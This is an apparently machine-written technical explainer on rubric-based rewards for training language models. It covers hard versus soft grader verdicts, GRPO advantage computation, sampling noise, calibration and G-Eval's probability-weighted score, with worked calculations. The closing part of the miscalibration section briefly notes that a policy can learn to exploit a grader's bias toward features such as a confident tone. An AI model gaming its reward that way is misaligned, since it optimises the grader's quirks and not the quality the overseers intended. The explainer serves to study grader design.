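# Probabilistic and sampled grader verdicts in rubric-based rewards

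## How a language-model grader produces a reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. Each response receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. A program can compute the reward for a maths problem with a known answer, or for code that must pass a set of tests, but a medical explanation has no such test. For tasks like that, developers often write a rubric, a list of separate requirements (criteria) that a good response should meet, and use a second language model, the grader, to check the response against it. Papers also call the grader a judge or a verifier.

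The grader usually gives each criterion a hard verdict, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It can also give a soft verdict, a number between 0 and 1 that partly reflects how close the decision was.

### From a rubric to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set out what is now the standard design with hard verdicts. OpenAI models, working from reference answers, wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. One prompt describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is dangerously acidic) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones require the response to apply the formula for the total bicarbonate deficit, which comes to 780 milliequivalents (mEq), and to clearly recommend giving about 150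 mEq over the four hours. Three more, marked important, cover why only part of the deficit is corrected at first, the calculation steps and the use of the patient's data. An optional criterion covers what the deficit indicates, and a "pitfall" criterion covers the risks of overcorrection.

In the experiments an essential criterion had weight 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9, with pitfalls worded so that avoiding the mistake earns the credit. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

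reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is its verdict, 0 or 1. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3, so a response that meets every criterion except the 150 mEq recommendation earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues note that cⱼ could take continuous values, but they used only pass-or-fail checks.

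They also tested a single overall score, where the grader reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 10, and the training code rescales that rating to the range from 0 to 1. This did best overall. Compared with training on a rating given without any rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, the weighted sum gives control over each criterion but needs tuning, while the single rating leaves the grader to weigh the criteria.

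A rating scale with more steps does not guarantee finer rewards. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score responses from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values. About 67% of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt were ties.

### From rewards to an update

Identical scores matter because of the way the policy learns. Gunjal and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt (16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*), the grader scores each of them, and the algorithm turns every reward into an advantage:

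advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens (words and word fragments) of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. Two other terms in GRPO keep each update small and keep the policy close to its starting point.

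Suppose the policy writes four responses to the bicarbonate question. Response B recommends "100 to 200 mEq" over the first four hours, and response C names no dose. The grader fails both on the dose criterion.

| Response | Criteria missed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| B | dose | 0.81 | 0 |
| C | dose | 0.81 | 0 |
| D | dose and formula | 0.62 | −1.41 |

The group mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.13. B and C are tied, so they get the same advantage even though one has a roughly right dose and the other has none. When the whole group ties, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) put a small floor under the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Ties on single criteria are very common. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), between 52%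 and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy, received the same verdict for every response in a group. Such a criterion shifts all the rewards equally, so subtracting the group mean removes its effect.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences in groups whose rewards lie close together, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out for questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If three responses have equal rewards and a fourth scores 0.02 higher, the advantages are +1.73 for the fourth and −0.58 for each of the others. They would be the same if the gap were 0.2. A small variation in the grader's output can therefore cause a full-sized update if the rewards are otherwise equal.

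### Three kinds of soft verdict

Response B is a borderline case because reasonable physicians could disagree about whether "100 to 200 mEq" is a clear recommendation of about 150. The grader's output often shows signs of this doubt.

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A token whose logit is 0.4 higher than another's is about one and a half times as probable. The model then outputs one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and the rest of the distribution is normally discarded.

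Suppose the grader must answer "Yes" or "No" on B's dose. It assigns probability 0.36 to "Yes", 0.54 to "No", and the remaining 0.10 to irrelevant tokens. If the code takes the most probable token, "No", the hard verdict is 0.

The **verdict-token probability** is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the grader gives "Yes" a probability of 0.36 and "No" a probability of 0.54, the result is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.40. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) use a slightly more general formula that sums the probabilities of all the tokens expressing each verdict. They call a sampled yes-or-no answer a "one-bit degradation" of this number. Computing the verdict-token probability takes a single call to the grader, but the developer needs access to the token probabilities, and a commercial service may provide them for only the 20 most probable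 tokens.

The **expected score** applies the same idea to a rating scale. Suppose the grader rates how fully B meets the dose criterion from 1 to 5, and the probabilities of the five ratings are 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results gives 3.10, or 0.53 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. Another response might have probabilities of 0.05, 0.35, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. Its most likely rating is also 3, but its expected score is 2.75. *TrustJudge* (2025) formalizes the argument that taking the most likely rating can give different distributions the same score. G-Eval's probability-weighted score is an early and influential use of the expected score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on human preference data. The expected score agreed with the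 human choice more often than the most likely rating did in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the difference came from ties, which counted as half right.

An **average over samples** doesn't require access to probabilities. The developer asks the grader the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and averages the answers. If four of ten answers on B's dose are "Yes", the vote fraction is 0.4. The developer can average numerical ratings in the same way. Ten samples require ten calls instead of one, and the vote fraction can still only change in steps of 0.1.

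When a grader answers immediately, each vote is a draw from the verdict-token distribution, so the vote fraction approaches the verdict-token probability as samples accumulate. The two differ when the grader writes out its reasoning first. That reasoning usually favors one verdict by the time it ends, and the token probability reflects only the doubt that remains after it. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o rated single responses, the average standard deviation of the rating distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. The reasoning can still vary between samples, so the votes may show disagreement that is absent from any single set of token probabilities.

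Using the 0.40 in the reward formula, with every other verdict unchanged, raises B's reward from 0.81 to 0.89 and breaks its tie with C. The four advantages become +1.24, +0.41, −0.14 and −1.51, so a soft verdict on one response changes the update for all four.

### Sampling noise and systematic error

Whether that change helps depends on the kind of error the grader makes. Sampling noise is variation between a grader's repeated judgments of the same response. Systematic error is the error that remains no matter how many times the grader repeats the judgment.

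In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, is also the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the majority. The median was only 4% to 6%, because the choices were nearly stable on most tasks and split almost evenly on a few. The test was designed to be hard, with closely matched responses. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so some of the changes in choice reflect a preference for a position in the prompt more than chance.

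Verdicts on rubric criteria vary much less between runs. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), ten repeated gradings of each of ten fixed solutions had an agreement rate of 0.983. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of rubric items. The wording of the criteria appears to matter. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), 2% of items changed verdict at least once in five gradings when a strong model had written the rubric, compared with 9% when a weaker one had. These samples are small, but they suggest that narrow, self-contained criteria leave little sampling noise for averaging to remove.

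Consistent verdicts are not evidence that a grader is accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on pairs of responses shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95, but their choices between the first and second position differed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. Collecting more verdicts from Qwen would only give a more precise measurement of its bias.

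A rubric grader that sees one response at a time can't favor a response for its position, but it can still make other errors. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of the criterion while leaving the response unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA, two families of open models. A language model wrote the reversed criteria and people checked them only by hand, so a few of the failures may be due to faulty reversals, though hardly most of them. Errors can also cluster on one criterion. In *Autorubric* (2026), a grader of student chemistry answers kept giving credit for partial explanations that the human grader had rejected, and on that criterion the two agreed less often than expected by chance.

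### Calibration

The softmax function does not guarantee that a soft verdict of 0.40 means a 40% chance that the criterion is met. A grader is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the criteria to which it gives 0.7 are in fact met. To check calibration, one sorts the verdicts into bins by probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of its criteria that humans labeled as met. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this procedure for a small trained grader. The table gives made-up figures for two graders.

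| Average stated probability in the bin | Share actually met, calibrated grader | Share actually met, overconfident grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The overconfident grader is off by 0.10 per bin on average. Real graders also tend to be overconfident, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), and the error can be much larger. Landesberg found an average gap of 0.27 for token probabilities in pairwise comparisons, against 0.12 when the grader had to state its probability in its answer. Dividing the logits by 1.75 before the softmax step was enough to calibrate the grader in *BERT-as-a-Judge* almost perfectly.

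Soft verdicts do not need to be calibrated if they are used only to rank answers, as Gulati and Wunder do for human review, because stretching or compressing the scale does not change the order. Calibration matters more for a rubric reward, which adds criteria together. If the grader's probabilities are too extreme on one criterion and accurate on another, the first has more influence on the reward than its weight should give it. With calibrated probabilities, the soft reward equals, on average, the reward that an errorless grader would have given. However, a calibrated grader can still be useless for training. If 60% of responses meet a criterion, a grader that answers 0.6 for every response is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish between responses.

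If physicians would accept response B's dose, B wrongly loses all credit for the criterion under the hard verdict of 0, but only 0.60 of it under the soft verdict of 0.40. If they would reject the dose, the hard verdict is correct and the soft verdict gives B 0.40 that it did not earn. In both cases, GRPO carries the difference between the two verdicts into the advantages of the other three responses. This leaves open whether soft verdicts reduce the harm that a grader's mistakes do to the policy or spread it over more criteria and responses.

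## What changes when verdicts are averaged: a worked calculation

Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and the grader's probabilities that response X meets them are 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The grader answers immediately, so if the code samples a verdict on the third criterion, it gets "Yes" 60% of the time. Response Y has the same probabilities except for 0.8 on the third criterion. The table compares four ways of computing the reward.

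| Method | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled verdict per criterion | 0.6625 on average, standard deviation 0.18 | 0.7125 on average, standard deviation 0.17 |
| Average of five sampled verdicts per criterion | 0.6625 on average, standard deviation 0.08 | 0.7125 on average, standard deviation 0.08 |
| The probabilities themselves | 0.6625 every time | 0.7125 every time |
| Probabilities thresholded at 0.5 | 0.75 every time | 0.75 every time |

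The soft reward for X is (0.95 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.6625. A reward from one sampled verdict per criterion averages 0.6625 over many gradings, but never equals it in a single grading. It is 0.75 in 50% of gradings, 0.5 in 35%, 1 in 10%, and 0.25 or 0 in the remaining 5%.

The standard deviations follow from a short formula. A verdict that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). If the code averages m independent samples of each verdict, and verdicts on different criteria are also independent, then

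variance of the reward = [w₁²p₁(1 − p₁) + … + wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)] / [m × (w₁ + … + wₖ)²]

For X with one sample, the variance is (0.0475 + 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.16) / 16 = 0.034, and the standard deviation is 0.18. Averaging five samples divides the variance by five and the standard deviation by about 2.2. The third criterion contributes 45% of the variance, because p(1 − p) is largest near 0.5, while the first contributes 9%. Each criterion's variance is multiplied by the square of its weight, so one heavy criterion with a doubtful verdict can produce most of the noise. With k equally weighted criteria at the same probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)/k, so a checklist gives a steadier reward than a single overall verdict, although correlation between the verdicts weakens this benefit.

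Thresholding also removes the noise, but X and Y now tie at 0.75, and only the soft reward separates them reliably. With one sampled verdict per criterion, Y scores higher than X in 38% of gradings, the same in 40% and lower in 23%. It would take roughly 70 samples of each verdict for Y to score higher 95% of the time.

### The same average update with less noise

Sampling does not favor or penalize any response on average. A verdict cⱼ that is 1 with probability pⱼ has an expectation of pⱼ, and the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations:

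E[hard reward] = (w₁E[c₁] + … + wₖE[cₖ]) / (w₁ + … + wₖ) = (w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ) = soft reward

This holds even if the verdicts on different criteria depend on each other.

The equality carries over to the training update if GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Let Rᵢ be the reward of response i, and let sᵢ be the change in the policy's parameters that raises the probability of that response fastest (formally, the gradient of its log-probability). For a group of G responses, with R̄ and s̄ as the group averages, the update is

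update = (1/G) × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) sᵢ = (1/G) × Σ Rᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)

The two sums are equal because subtracting R̄ from every reward has the same total effect as subtracting s̄ from every sᵢ. The policy generates its responses before the grader scores them, so the terms sᵢ − s̄ do not depend on the verdicts. Averaging over the grader's possible verdicts therefore replaces each Rᵢ with its expectation, the soft reward, so sampled and soft rewards give the same expected update.

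The variance differs. By the law of total variance,

variance with sampled verdicts = variance with soft verdicts + average variance due to the grader's sampling

The last term can't be negative, and it is zero only if the sampling never changes the update. This replacement of a random quantity with its conditional expectation is called Rao-Blackwellization. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the same argument to replace a sampled answer with the probability of the correct one.

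*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such noise can matter by training models to recommend films in answer to Reddit requests, which had replies from an average of 5.3 people each. The existing method scored the model's lists against one randomly chosen person's suggestions. That choice accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages, and in 55% of comparisons all eight lists had the same score. Scoring against everyone's suggestions reduced the share of ties to 12%. The people in this experiment correspond to the grader's samples, but they disagree far more than repeated verdicts on a narrow criterion do, so averaging would help a rubric grader less. The proof also covers only a single update from a fixed policy, so it does not predict the outcome of a whole training run.

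### Where the equality fails

A threshold is nonlinear, so it changes the expectation as well as the variance. It turns the third criterion's 0.6 into 1, which raises X's reward from 0.6625 to 0.75. A majority vote has the same effect more gradually. With five samples, the majority passes the third criterion 68% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. The expected fraction of "Yes" votes stays at 0.6 regardless of the number of votes.

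Running the grader at temperature 0, where it always outputs its most probable token, also thresholds its verdict when there are two possible answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against using temperature 0 to reduce noise in benchmark scores. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. Rounding each to 0 or 1 triples the variance to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, rounding also raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

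Multiplying soft verdicts gives the same average reward as multiplying sampled ones if the sampled verdicts are independent. Suppose a response earns credit only if it meets all four criteria. With independent verdicts, X passes with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is also the product of its soft verdicts. The two differ when the verdicts are not independent. If a grader judges two criteria in one pass and always gives them the same verdict, each with a 0.6 probability of passing, the response passes both 60% of the time, but the product of the soft verdicts is 0.36. The same mismatch occurs if the code uses one verdict twice, once as a condition for other credit and once for its own.

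The reward in *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a product that avoids this problem. The paper trains a model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model then follows. Half of the reward is the second model's success, and the other half is a rubric score multiplied by the measured gain in the second model's success rate from having the reasoning. The gain is noisy because it is measured over a limited number of attempts. The rubric score is computed from a trained reward model's output probabilities without sampling, so the average of the product equals the rubric score times the average gain.

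GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is the most important exception, because it applies to every group. The effect is clearest with two responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so the better response gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, no matter how close the rewards are. The table shows how this affects Y in a group with X.

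| | Soft reward | One sampled verdict per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Y's average advantage without division | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Y's average advantage with division | +1 | +0.15 |

With sampled verdicts, Y's advantage is +1 in 38% of gradings, 0 in 40% and −1 in 23%, which averages to 0.15. The two rewards still have the same expectation, but the expected push toward Y is now more than six times as strong with the soft reward. This helps if Y really is better on the third criterion. If the gap between 0.6 and 0.8 is a quirk of the grader, the soft reward makes it affect the policy at full strength every time, while sampling noise would have weakened the effect.

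Larger groups have a related problem. Li and colleagues show that with pass-or-fail rewards and eight responses, the standard deviation of a group whose rewards aren't all equal lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it rescales all such groups by similar amounts. Fractional rewards have no such minimum, so the division can make a tiny gap between rewards count as much as a large one. In one of their runs with averaged rewards, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training diverged after about 850 steps. But on another small model, with an added control on the length of the lists, the averaged reward worked as well as a pass-or-fail reward, so the magnification is a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

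The division can also change what a policy learns without making training unstable. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, rewarding it with scoring rules that give honest probabilities the best expected score. With the division on, the model's probabilities became too extreme and its scores steadily worsened under both rules tested, although it picked the right outcome about as often as before.

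The GRPO variant Dr. GRPO omits the division by the group's standard deviation, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every response has the same reward, but this filter would rarely act on soft rewards because they almost never tie exactly. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which a single group barely affects.

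Another way to remove the noise is to keep the division but average the advantages instead of the rewards. Li and colleagues did this with advantages computed separately for each person's suggestions. This preserved the original method's expected update exactly and raised recall, the share of people's suggestions that appear in the model's list, by 0.93 percentage points. Applied to repeated verdicts on X and Y, the same procedure would give Y an advantage close to +0.15 instead of +1.

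### When noise swamps real differences

Whether sampling noise matters depends on how far apart the responses in a group are. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive the probability that a response gets an advantage with the correct sign. For a response whose noise-free reward lies one standard deviation from the group mean,

P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

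SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the noise-free rewards in the group divided by the variance of the noise. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula assumes that the noise is independent and normally distributed, with the same variance for every response. The noise from a few pass-or-fail verdicts meets these assumptions only approximately.

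The next table applies the formula to groups of eight, using the noise calculated for X. Here the formula accounts only for sampling noise, so a sign is "correct" if it matches the one the soft reward would give.

| Standard deviation of soft rewards in the group | Correct sign, one sample | Correct sign, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 74% |
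| 0.02 | 55% | 60% |

At a spread of 0.02, a single grading is barely better than a coin toss, and it is even closer to chance for most responses, because they lie nearer the mean than the one in the formula. Once the noise is small compared with the real differences, each extra sample helps less. Miller calculates this for benchmark questions with pass-or-fail answers and evenly spread difficulty. Two samples per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

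GRPO's division magnifies the noise most when the responses in a group are almost equally good. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound if the noise stays the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the rewards came from a learned reward model, whose scores are dense and noisy, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

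Noise in one response's score also changes the advantages of the others in its group, because they share a mean and a standard deviation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, had the same grader score fixed groups of responses twice against a rubric. The two gradings sometimes produced updates that pointed in partly opposite directions. The effect also depended on the current policy, so similar shifts in the advantages could lead to quite different updates at different stages of training. Their method estimates how likely each group's update is to reverse under a second grading and trains only on groups where that risk is low.

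A grader with no sampling noise can still give unstable rewards. Zheng and colleagues asked three models to rate travel plans for several people on a scale of 1 to 10. At temperature 0, Gemini 3 Flash gave an unchanged plan the same score every time. But when the researchers reordered or reworded a plan without changing its content, the scores had a variance of up to 1.72. Changing only the order in which the travelers were discussed raised one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Responses in a GRPO group always differ in order and wording, so this error affects how they compare. Neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling of the same text can remove it.

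### Graders that write out their reasoning

The zero in the table for X and Y also depends on the grader answering immediately. If it reasons first, there are two sources of randomness: it samples a chain of reasoning, and then it samples a verdict given that chain. Let q be the probability of "Yes" at the end of a particular chain. The overall probability p is the average of q over all chains, and the variance of a sampled verdict splits into two parts:

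p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The first term on the right is the doubt that remains within one chain, and the second is the disagreement between chains. Suppose five of every eight chains end with q = 0.9 and the other three with q = 0.1. Then p = 0.6, as for X on the third criterion, and the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is within chains and 0.15 is between chains.

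Reading the token probability after one chain removes only the 0.09. The verdict is then 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the chain. The developer must sample more chains to reduce the rest. Averaging the token probabilities from m chains leaves a variance of 0.15/m, compared with 0.24/m for a plain vote.

In practice, the part within chains can be close to zero. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied language models that check claims against evidence and write their reasoning before choosing one of four verdicts. Over 279 responses from one open model, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. However, when the same model ran on another provider's servers with the same prompts, again without random sampling, 22% of the verdicts were different. The 22% comes from one model on two services and may not be typical, but it shows that a near-certain token probability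 does not guarantee a repeatable verdict.

Leaving out the reasoning makes the token probabilities more informative, but it may make the grader less accurate on hard criteria. In tests by Wang and colleagues, graders that rated one response at a time usually did better without reasoning. On RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the expected score was used, but by only 1.4 when the most likely rating was used. When graders chose directly between two responses, most did better with reasoning. A developer who wants both reasoning and an informative probability can sample several chains of reasoning, which takes more compute.

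### Whether a soft verdict reduces an error or spreads it

So far the comparison has been with the grader's own average verdict, which may be wrong. Now suppose the grader is calibrated, so that, for example, 60% of the responses it scores 0.6 on a criterion meet that criterion. The errors against the truth are as follows.

| Verdict | Error if the criterion is met (60% of cases) | Error if it is not met (40% of cases) | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
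|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Thresholded, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One sample | 1 in 40% of draws | 1 in 60% of draws | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The soft verdict spreads the error across all responses, whereas the threshold scores 60% of them exactly right, and the average absolute error rises from 0.40 to 0.48 per response. The soft verdict also replaces a few large errors with many smaller ones, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.40 to 0.24. At any other probability except 0, 0.5 and 1, it also has a larger absolute error and a smaller squared error than the threshold. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between measures of a grader: accuracy favors picking the likelier answer, whereas expected squared error is lowest when the grader reports its exact confidence.

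Squared error is the better guide for training, because the policy learns from differences between responses, added up over many criteria and groups, and small errors in both directions tend to cancel. Thresholding exaggerates differences that cross the cutoff and erases the others. Suppose two responses have calibrated probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 on a criterion. The true difference between them is 0.2 on average, which is exactly what the soft verdicts give, but thresholding turns it into 1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the average true difference is still 0.2, but thresholding turns it into 0.

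Calibration guarantees only that the errors cancel across all the responses that get 0.6. A response that meets the criterion gets 0.4 too little every time, and one that doesn't gets 0.6 too much every time. Training changes which responses get 0.6. Suppose the failures among them are mostly vague but confident answers. The soft reward doesn't favor the good answers over the vague ones, since both earn 0.6. If the policy drifts toward vague answers, the share that meet the criterion might fall from 60% to 30% while the grader still gives 0.6. The grader is then no longer calibrated, and the errors no longer cancel.

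### Miscalibration as a hidden change of weights

A miscalibrated grader can distort a rubric even if it ranks responses correctly on every single criterion. Suppose that on criterion j the grader reports aⱼ + bⱼtⱼ, where tⱼ is the probability that a calibrated grader would give. The reward becomes

reward = (w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ) + (w₁b₁t₁ + … + wₖbₖtₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

The first fraction is the same for every response to the prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. In the second, each criterion has weight wⱼbⱼ instead of wⱼ. The grader lowers a criterion's weight when its verdicts are too cautious (bⱼ below 1) and raises it when they are too extreme (bⱼ above 1).

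In the bicarbonate rubric, the essential dose criterion had weight 1.0 and the calculation steps had weight 0.7. Suppose the grader is calibrated on the steps, but on the dose it reports 0.25 + 0.5t, where t is the true probability, so it reports 0.1 as 0.3 and 0.9 as 0.7. The dose's effective weight falls to 0.5, below the steps' 0.7. One response has true probabilities of 0.9 on the dose and 0.2 on the steps, and another has 0.2 on the dose and 0.9 on the steps.

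| | Good dose, poor steps | Poor dose, good steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with calibrated probabilities | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Weighted sum with reported probabilities | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The order reverses, and GRPO would train the policy toward the response with the worse dose. More samples do not help, because the grader's average verdict has the same fault. A single b shared by all criteria would be harmless, because it scales every difference equally and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The harm arises when b differs between criteria, so a developer has to check calibration for each criterion, since one correction fitted to the whole rubric could leave the weights wrong.

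Hard verdicts have the same problem if the grader makes mistakes at fixed rates. Let FP be the share of unmet criteria that it passes and FN the share of met criteria that it fails. The average verdict is then FP + (1 − FN − FP) × truth, a form that *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also uses. Here b = 1 − FN − FP, so with 10% false passes and 30% false fails, the criterion keeps 60% of its weight.

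*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when the reward is a single pass-or-fail verdict, with no other criteria weighed against it, GRPO still moves the policy toward correct answers on average if b is positive, and away from them if b is negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this on coding tasks by randomly flipping verdicts during training. The policy's best average score on the unit tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.899 at 15%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.851 at 40%. It fell to 0.781 only at 50%, where b is zero and the verdicts carry no information. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

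A rubric does not have that protection, because error rates that are tolerable for a single verdict can change the balance between criteria. Hidden weights also describe the reward only if a and b are the same for all responses. If the grader's mistakes depend on a feature of the response, such as a confident tone, the policy can learn to produce more of that feature, and no fixed set of weights describes the reward it is optimizing.

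## G-Eval's probability-weighted score

The expected score became common for evaluating finished text outside of model training. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used it to rate news summaries and chatbot replies with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the time, many researchers scored summaries with programs such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE scores agree poorly with human ratings.

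G-Eval rates one quality at a time. For coherence, the developer writes a short description of the task and defines coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The grader uses these to write its own evaluation steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. These steps go into the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form ending in "Coherence:", which the grader completes with a number. Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, but the steps contain no reasoning about any particular summary.

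G-Eval then computes the expected score, where p(1) is the probability of a rating of 1, and so on:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

In the paper's example, an article describes a football pundit's row with a midfielder who came on as a late substitute. The summary wrongly says the pundit was the substitute, and G-Eval gives it 2.59 for coherence. The made-up probabilities below would produce that score.

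| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Rating × probability | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 2.59 |

The most likely rating is 3. Rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, that rating is 0.50 and the expected score is 0.40.

Liu and colleagues had two reasons for the weighting. On some tasks the grader gives nearly everything the same number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, so its ratings correlate weakly with human ones. It also answers in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties.

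GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings at temperature 1 and used the share of each rating as its probability. The weighted sum is therefore the average of the 20 ratings. With the probabilities in the table, a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.87, and the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.20. This method could not reliably order two summaries whose true scores differ by 0.1.

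In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) took 100 samples to rate summaries of product reviews, which would cut the error to 0.09. The correlation with human ratings generally rose with the number of samples, and so did the cost. They sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes the grader's more likely ratings come up even more often. Two ratings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 come up 64% and 36% of the time, so the average approaches a slightly different number from the one G-Eval's formula gives.

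### The 2023 results

The main test used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems, with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives two measures of how closely G-Eval's ranking of the summaries matches the human ranking, averaged over the four qualities. Both are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Grader | Spearman, weighted | Spearman, unweighted | Kendall, weighted | Kendall, unweighted |
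|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.502 | 0.418 | 0.446 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.317 |

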